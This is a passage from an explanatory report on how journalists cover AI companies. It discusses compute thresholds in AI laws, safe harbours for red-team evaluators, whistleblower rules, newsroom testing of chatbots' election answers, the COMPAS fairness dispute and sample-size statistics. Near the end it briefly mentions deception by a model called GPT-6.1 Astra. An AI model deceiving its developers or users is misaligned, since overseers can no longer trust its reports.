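The error matters because some laws apply only to models above a set amount of computing. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported on a statement the same day by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He said a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could miss capable models, and that relying on it alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic had recommended 10^25 instead. An independent expert who told a reporter in good faith that the higher threshold would catch every leading Claude model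 would have been wrong, with no way to find out.

McCandlish said that publishing the information would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage. Outsiders' mistakes lasted because the only people who knew the answer had this reason to keep it secret, not because anyone was flattering Anthropic or protecting a source.

### Making evaluators less dependent

Legal protection would help people who test models without an invitation. Companies' terms of service can forbid some kinds of testing, and a company can close a tester's account. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to test each other's models. *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* reports that Anthropic soon afterwards cut off a separate OpenAI team's access over what it said was a breach of its terms. An academic with one account would have even less bargaining power than OpenAI. *A Safe Harbor for AI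 Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes that companies promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test their systems in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. That promise would not give anyone access to unreleased models.

AI companies could pay into a common fund and a separate board could assign the evaluators, so that no evaluator's income would depend on the company it evaluates. The US Senate backed a similar plan for credit rating agencies in 2010, but the final law only ordered a study, and regulators never adopted the plan. Foundation funding already keeps METR from depending on companies' fees, but companies can still choose METR over a harsher evaluator, which an assigning board would prevent.

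In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) proposes a more drastic rule. A company could not use a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use that model for at least 90 days. This would give anyone with a developer account, including reporters, access to the newest models. It would also give criminals access, and many Anthropic and OpenAI employees reportedly doubt that their companies' strongest models can be released safely.

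Disclosure laws can supply information that companies might not volunteer. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier AI companies to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so an executive who misleads a reporter about it may face legal consequences. But companies can redact trade secrets, and the law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If Kaplan is right, most of the year's Claude models fall below that threshold.

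The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The company must then assess the model's risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, which can demand documents and run its own tests on the model. The Office can therefore check the company's claims, but most of what it learns is confidential, so reporters would benefit mainly from the decisions it announces.

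Whistleblower laws differ most on whether people can go to the press. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It doesn't protect them if they take the same information to a newspaper. EU rules, which have applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, can protect people who go public if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or if there is an imminent danger to the public. These rules would do little for most staff in San Francisco. The OpenAI employees who shared their exit agreements with Vox took a risk without protection from either law.

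The US government's checks remain the hardest to report on. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework under which companies can give the government their leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework works like licensing in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. When Greg Brockman said that the government had asked for no changes to Astra, reporters had no way to check what officials had tested or what would have made them object.

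## Technical reporting desks and newsroom rules

A technical reporting desk is a newsroom team that can test AI products, analyse data and read technical papers itself. It chooses its own questions, so a company can't stop a story by cancelling an interview.

### How a desk runs a test

The team should write down what it wants to find out and what will count as a wrong answer before it sees any results. A reporter who decides afterwards can nearly always find a definition that produces a story. The team then puts the same questions to every product and saves each prompt and answer with the date, model version and settings, because companies change their products often and the answers may be impossible to reproduce. Outside specialists review the method. The company sees the results and can reply, and the newsroom publishes the data so that readers who doubt the conclusion can check it.

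For *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, the non-profit newsroom Proof News gathered more than 40 election officials, AI experts and journalists in January 2024 to rate five models' answers to 26 questions a voter might ask. About half of the 130 answers were judged inaccurate by a majority of raters. One of the inaccurate answers was that Californians could vote by text message.

Proof News sent each company its own model's answers and the experts' ratings, and published the full data. Its *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries* also describes some weaknesses in the method. Raters could see which model had written each answer, and they voted aloud or by raising their hands, so they may have influenced one another.

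### "Machine Bias" and the dispute over fairness

The best-known newsroom test of an algorithm is "Machine Bias", ProPublica's May 2016 investigation of COMPAS, a program that US courts used to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime. The program's maker, Northpointe, kept the exact calculations secret. ProPublica got the scores from a Florida sheriff's office through a public records request, so it didn't need the company's cooperation.

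*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) compared the risk scores of more than 10,000 defendants with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had given a medium or high risk score to 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white ones, a disparity ProPublica called bias.

Northpointe rejected the analysis and defended COMPAS with a different measure, the share of defendants with a medium or high score who reoffended. That share was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, so such a score meant roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups.

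Both sides' figures were right. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 30 of 100 in another. A program flags 60% of the future reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. In the first group it correctly flags 30 people and wrongly flags 20. In the second it correctly flags 18 and wrongly flags 12. The program treats the groups equally by Northpointe's measure, which is the share of flagged people who reoffend. But it is badly unfair by ProPublica's, because it wrongly flags 40% of the people in the first group who would not have reoffended (20 of 50) and only 17% of those in the second (12 of 70).

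Researchers including Alexandra Chouldechova and Jon Kleinberg soon proved that an imperfect program can't satisfy both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. Choosing between them is partly a moral question that more data can't settle. ProPublica had good reason to care about people wrongly labelled dangerous, but its readers would have understood the finding better if they had known that another reasonable definition of fairness gave a different answer.

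ProPublica's decision to publish its data has held up better than its choice of a single measure. *Predicting Crime*, an online statistics lesson, replicates the analysis from the public file, and the lecture *COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* presents the investigation as a model of reproducible work. Publishing the data also allowed *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) to show that ProPublica had applied its two-year cutoff to people who didn't reoffend but not to those who did, which raised the apparent reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%. Correcting the error hardly changed the shares of people wrongly flagged, so the main finding stood. The error went unreported for three years, but outsiders could not have found a similar one in Northpointe's formula, because it is secret.

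### Staff, money and the EBU study

Two of the journalists behind "Machine Bias", Julia Angwin and Jeff Larson, later founded The Markup, a newsroom built around tests like this. It began publishing in 2020 with $20 million from Craig Newmark, the founder of Craigslist, and planned to employ about two dozen journalists. The Markup published data and code with its investigations and invited companies to challenge the findings before publication. Few newsrooms could raise that much money, and even The Markup did not stay independent, becoming part of the news site CalMatters in 2024. By then, Angwin had left and founded Proof News.

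Newsrooms can also share the work. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC organised a test of four AI assistants by 22 broadcasters in 18 countries. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that 271 journalists judged 2,709 answers to 30 shared news questions and 353 answers to local ones, or only about 11 answers each. The organisers hid the assistants' names from the journalists, which Proof News had not done.

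The main finding was that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Gemini did worst by far, but the counts in the report's appendix give a more complicated picture:

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem | Significant factual inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

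The last column leaves out misquotations, which the journalists rated separately. By that measure Gemini had the lowest rate of serious factual errors. Its overall result was poor mainly because of missing, wrong or unverifiable sources. A reporter who wrote that Gemini got the news wrong three times out of four would have misread the study.

The broadcasters also had a stake in the result, because they were judging how AI products used their own journalism and wanted more control over that use and more pressure from regulators. In their prompts, they told the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which most users wouldn't do.

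The study was also slow, given how quickly assistants can improve. The broadcasters collected the answers in May and June 2025 and published in October, by which time ChatGPT's free version had moved to a newer model. In the BBC's tests, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in its first round to 37% in this one. EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

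Training costs less than a permanent desk. The Tarbell fellowships described earlier put reporters with some knowledge of AI into newsrooms. In 2024 the Pulitzer Center, a journalism non-profit, started the AI Spotlight Series, a course led by Karen Hao. No published study seems to have compared reporters' errors before and after either kind of training.

### Seven chatbots and a voter's questions

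Other organisations did much of the testing that newsrooms reported in 2026. In November, NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) described one such test, in which the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots about voting logistics. In October, 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

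Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The objection is fair in principle. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026*, for example, describes a plan to show ChatGPT users voting information from the non-profit Democracy Works starting that autumn, and a test run through a developer interface could miss such a feature.

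Meta had raised the same objection in 2024, when it called Proof News' results "meaningless" because they came from a developer interface. Anthropic had said that its pop-up directing voters to a reliable website would not appear there. Anyone planning a test in 2026 could therefore have known to try the consumer product too. Results from the developer interface still matter, because other companies build their own apps on it and voters may use those apps without knowing which model they run on.

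The non-profit replied that it had got comparable results on the web interface. If so, missing safeguards don't explain Claude's score, but the reply is weaker if the non-profit asked only a few questions there.

### How many questions are enough

Suppose a chatbot gets 28 of 200 questions wrong, or 14%. Another 200 questions of the same kind would probably give a slightly different figure. The usual size of that variation, called the standard error, is

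√(0.14 × 0.86 / 200) = 0.0245, or about 2.5 percentage points.

The 95% range, about two standard errors either side of the measured error rate, is roughly 9% to 19%. If the desk repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the ranges calculated this way would contain the chatbot's true error rate.

Suppose a rival gets 20 of 200 wrong, or 10%. The gap is four points, with a 95% range of about −2 to +10. That range includes zero, so the desk can't tell which chatbot is better, and a headline ranking them would be unjustified.

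With about 500 questions for each chatbot, a measured gap of four points would be just large enough to rule out chance by this standard. But the measured gap varies from sample to sample, so to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 14% and 10%, the desk would need a little over 1,000 questions for each. If checking an answer takes ten minutes, checking 1,000 answers from each of seven chatbots would take one person about 1,170 hours, more than half a year of full-time work.

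Bigger differences take far fewer questions to detect. About 50 questions each would usually be enough to distinguish a chatbot that is wrong a third of the time from one that is wrong a tenth of the time. With 200 questions each, the gap NPR reported between Claude and ChatGPT would therefore be far too large to be due to chance, but the gap between Claude and Copilot would not be large enough to rule chance out. If the non-profit had put 200 questions to Claude through each interface, a difference of up to about nine points could have been due to chance.

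Desks can save some work by asking every chatbot the same questions and looking only at those where one is right and the other wrong. Say the two chatbots in the example both fail on 16 of the 200 questions. The first then fails alone on 12 and the second alone on 4. Two equally good chatbots would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time, so the result is suggestive but not convincing. If the same pattern held over 400 questions, the split would be 24 to 8, and the chance of one at least that uneven would be less than 1%. Readers can make this comparison themselves only if the desk publishes each answer as well as the totals.

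The same arithmetic applies to a larger test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) put 150 English voter questions to each of six models in June. They rated 89% of GPT-5.5's answers accurate and complete, against 84% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the answers are treated as separate samples, Claude is clearly behind, but the order of the top two could easily be due to chance. De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question only once and advised readers to treat differences between models as indicative rather than exact.

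Only 55% of the answers were accurate and complete when they asked in Spanish, compared with 71% in English.

More questions can't fix a misleading definition of "wrong". Three tests of election answers in 2026 produced failure rates from 12% to 90%:

| Test | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue, June | Inaccurate or outdated | 12% |
| The same answers | Inaccurate, outdated or incomplete | 29% |
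| Innovating for the Public Good, October | Wrong or outdated | 14% |
| Forum AI, published in May | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| The same test | Any failure of accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

The figures in the last two rows come from Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Forum AI's questions covered more about elections than voting logistics, so its results don't contradict the other two. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue chose ten states partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute, which probably made its test harder than average. The rates in the two tests that counted wrong or outdated answers about voting were similar, at 12% and 14%.

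A desk gets more useful replies from companies when it shows them its data before publication. When the Forum AI results came out, Anthropic said in The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) that it would welcome the chance to review the underlying data. Anthropic apparently hadn't seen the data, so it couldn't dispute a particular answer. Two years earlier, Proof News had given companies the chance to review its data, and only Meta disputed its method.

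### What a desk can't test

A technical desk can test only what a company has released, so it would not have found OpenAI's exit agreements or the deception in GPT-6.1 Astra. For stories like these, reporters still need people inside the company, documents, or evaluators with better access.

A desk also depends on the company for the accounts it uses in testing. Proof News told the services it used that it planned to run tests. The disclosure was honest, but it could help a company identify the testers and treat them differently. The company can also close an account, and fear of legal action can stop a test altogether. In 2021 the German non-profit AlgorithmWatch shut down a study of Instagram after what it took to be a legal threat from Facebook. Facebook denied making one. When AlgorithmWatch later tested chatbots on German state elections, it recommended programmes to give researchers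 more access.

### Rules that cost less than a desk

A newsroom that can't afford to run its own tests can still set rules for how its reporters deal with companies. These rules cost little, but most of the evidence that they work is weak.

Among newsroom rules, seeking outside comment before an embargo lifts has the best evidence behind it. *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news* (Bossema et al., 2019) examined 668 British and 185 Dutch articles about new research. The odds that an article exaggerated cause and effect were 2.6 times as high if it lacked a quotation from an independent expert. Only about 7% of the articles had one. Careful reporters may be more likely both to call an expert and to avoid exaggeration, so the quotation itself may explain only part of the difference.

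In 2012, French researchers let reporters see a study of rats fed genetically modified maize only if they promised not to consult other scientists before the embargo lifted. The first stories carried alarming claims about tumours. Other scientists soon pointed out serious flaws, and the journal retracted the paper the following year. An outlet that refuses such terms will publish later than its rivals, which is a real disadvantage when launch stories appear within seconds of each other. It could accept only embargoes that allow confidential outside review, or withhold judgement on the claims until an expert has seen them.

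If newsrooms disclosed the terms of access, readers would at least know what a reporter had agreed to. The New York Times did this in a 2014 story about US rules on electronic cigarettes, explaining that officials had briefed journalists on condition that they not speak to industry or health groups until the announcement. A story about a model launch could include a similar sentence to explain why it quotes no outside experts.

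However, disclosure may not improve the reporting. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore paid some advisers more if the people they advised overestimated the value of a jar of coins. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive gave higher estimates than those who didn't, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. Journalists are not paid advisers, and nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on access to AI companies. But the result is a good reason to check claims even when a story includes a disclosure.

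There is even less evidence on quote approval, in which a source agrees to an interview only if they or a press officer can review or change the quotes afterwards. The New York Times banned the practice in 2012 after reporting how common it had become in political coverage. No study appears to have compared the paper's accuracy or access before and after the ban. The argument for the ban is mainly one of principle, since an executive who can remove an awkward remark can remove the most useful part of the interview. Reporters can still check technical facts with a company without giving it approval over quotes.

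Separating beat reporters from investigators is meant to let an investigator publish a damaging story without a beat reporter losing her sources. John Carreyrou's work on Theranos shows that an investigator can succeed without the founder's cooperation, but such successes don't show that the separation caused them. A company can also punish the whole outlet. In 2017 Disney barred Los Angeles Times film critics from advance screenings because of the newspaper's investigation of its business dealings in Anaheim, although the critics hadn't written it. Disney backed down within days after several critics' groups excluded its films from their awards. Joint action by competitors thus protected the newspaper after the separation had failed to. That is only one case, and AI reporters who compete for early briefings may find it harder to act together.

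Rotating beats would limit how long a reporter stays close to the same executives. Li found that experienced reporters' articles lost their predictive value when the reporters were very close to one company, which gives rotation some indirect support. But Li didn't study rotation, and no direct evidence shows that it improves coverage of AI companies. Rotation would also move reporters off the beat after they had spent months learning which benchmark scores can be compared.

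Rotating reporters to new subjects has a newer drawback because of how chatbots find news. Pachal (2026), in *AI is changing which journalists matter to PR*, reports that AI services often cite specialists at small publications ahead of better-known outlets, and that public relations firms now track which journalists get cited. A specialist who changes subject every two years may lose that influence. A large newsroom could instead keep its reporters on AI but move them between companies, so that a reporter who has covered OpenAI for two years then covers Anthropic. She would keep her technical knowledge but lose some of her closest contacts, which would give her less reason to hold back criticism.
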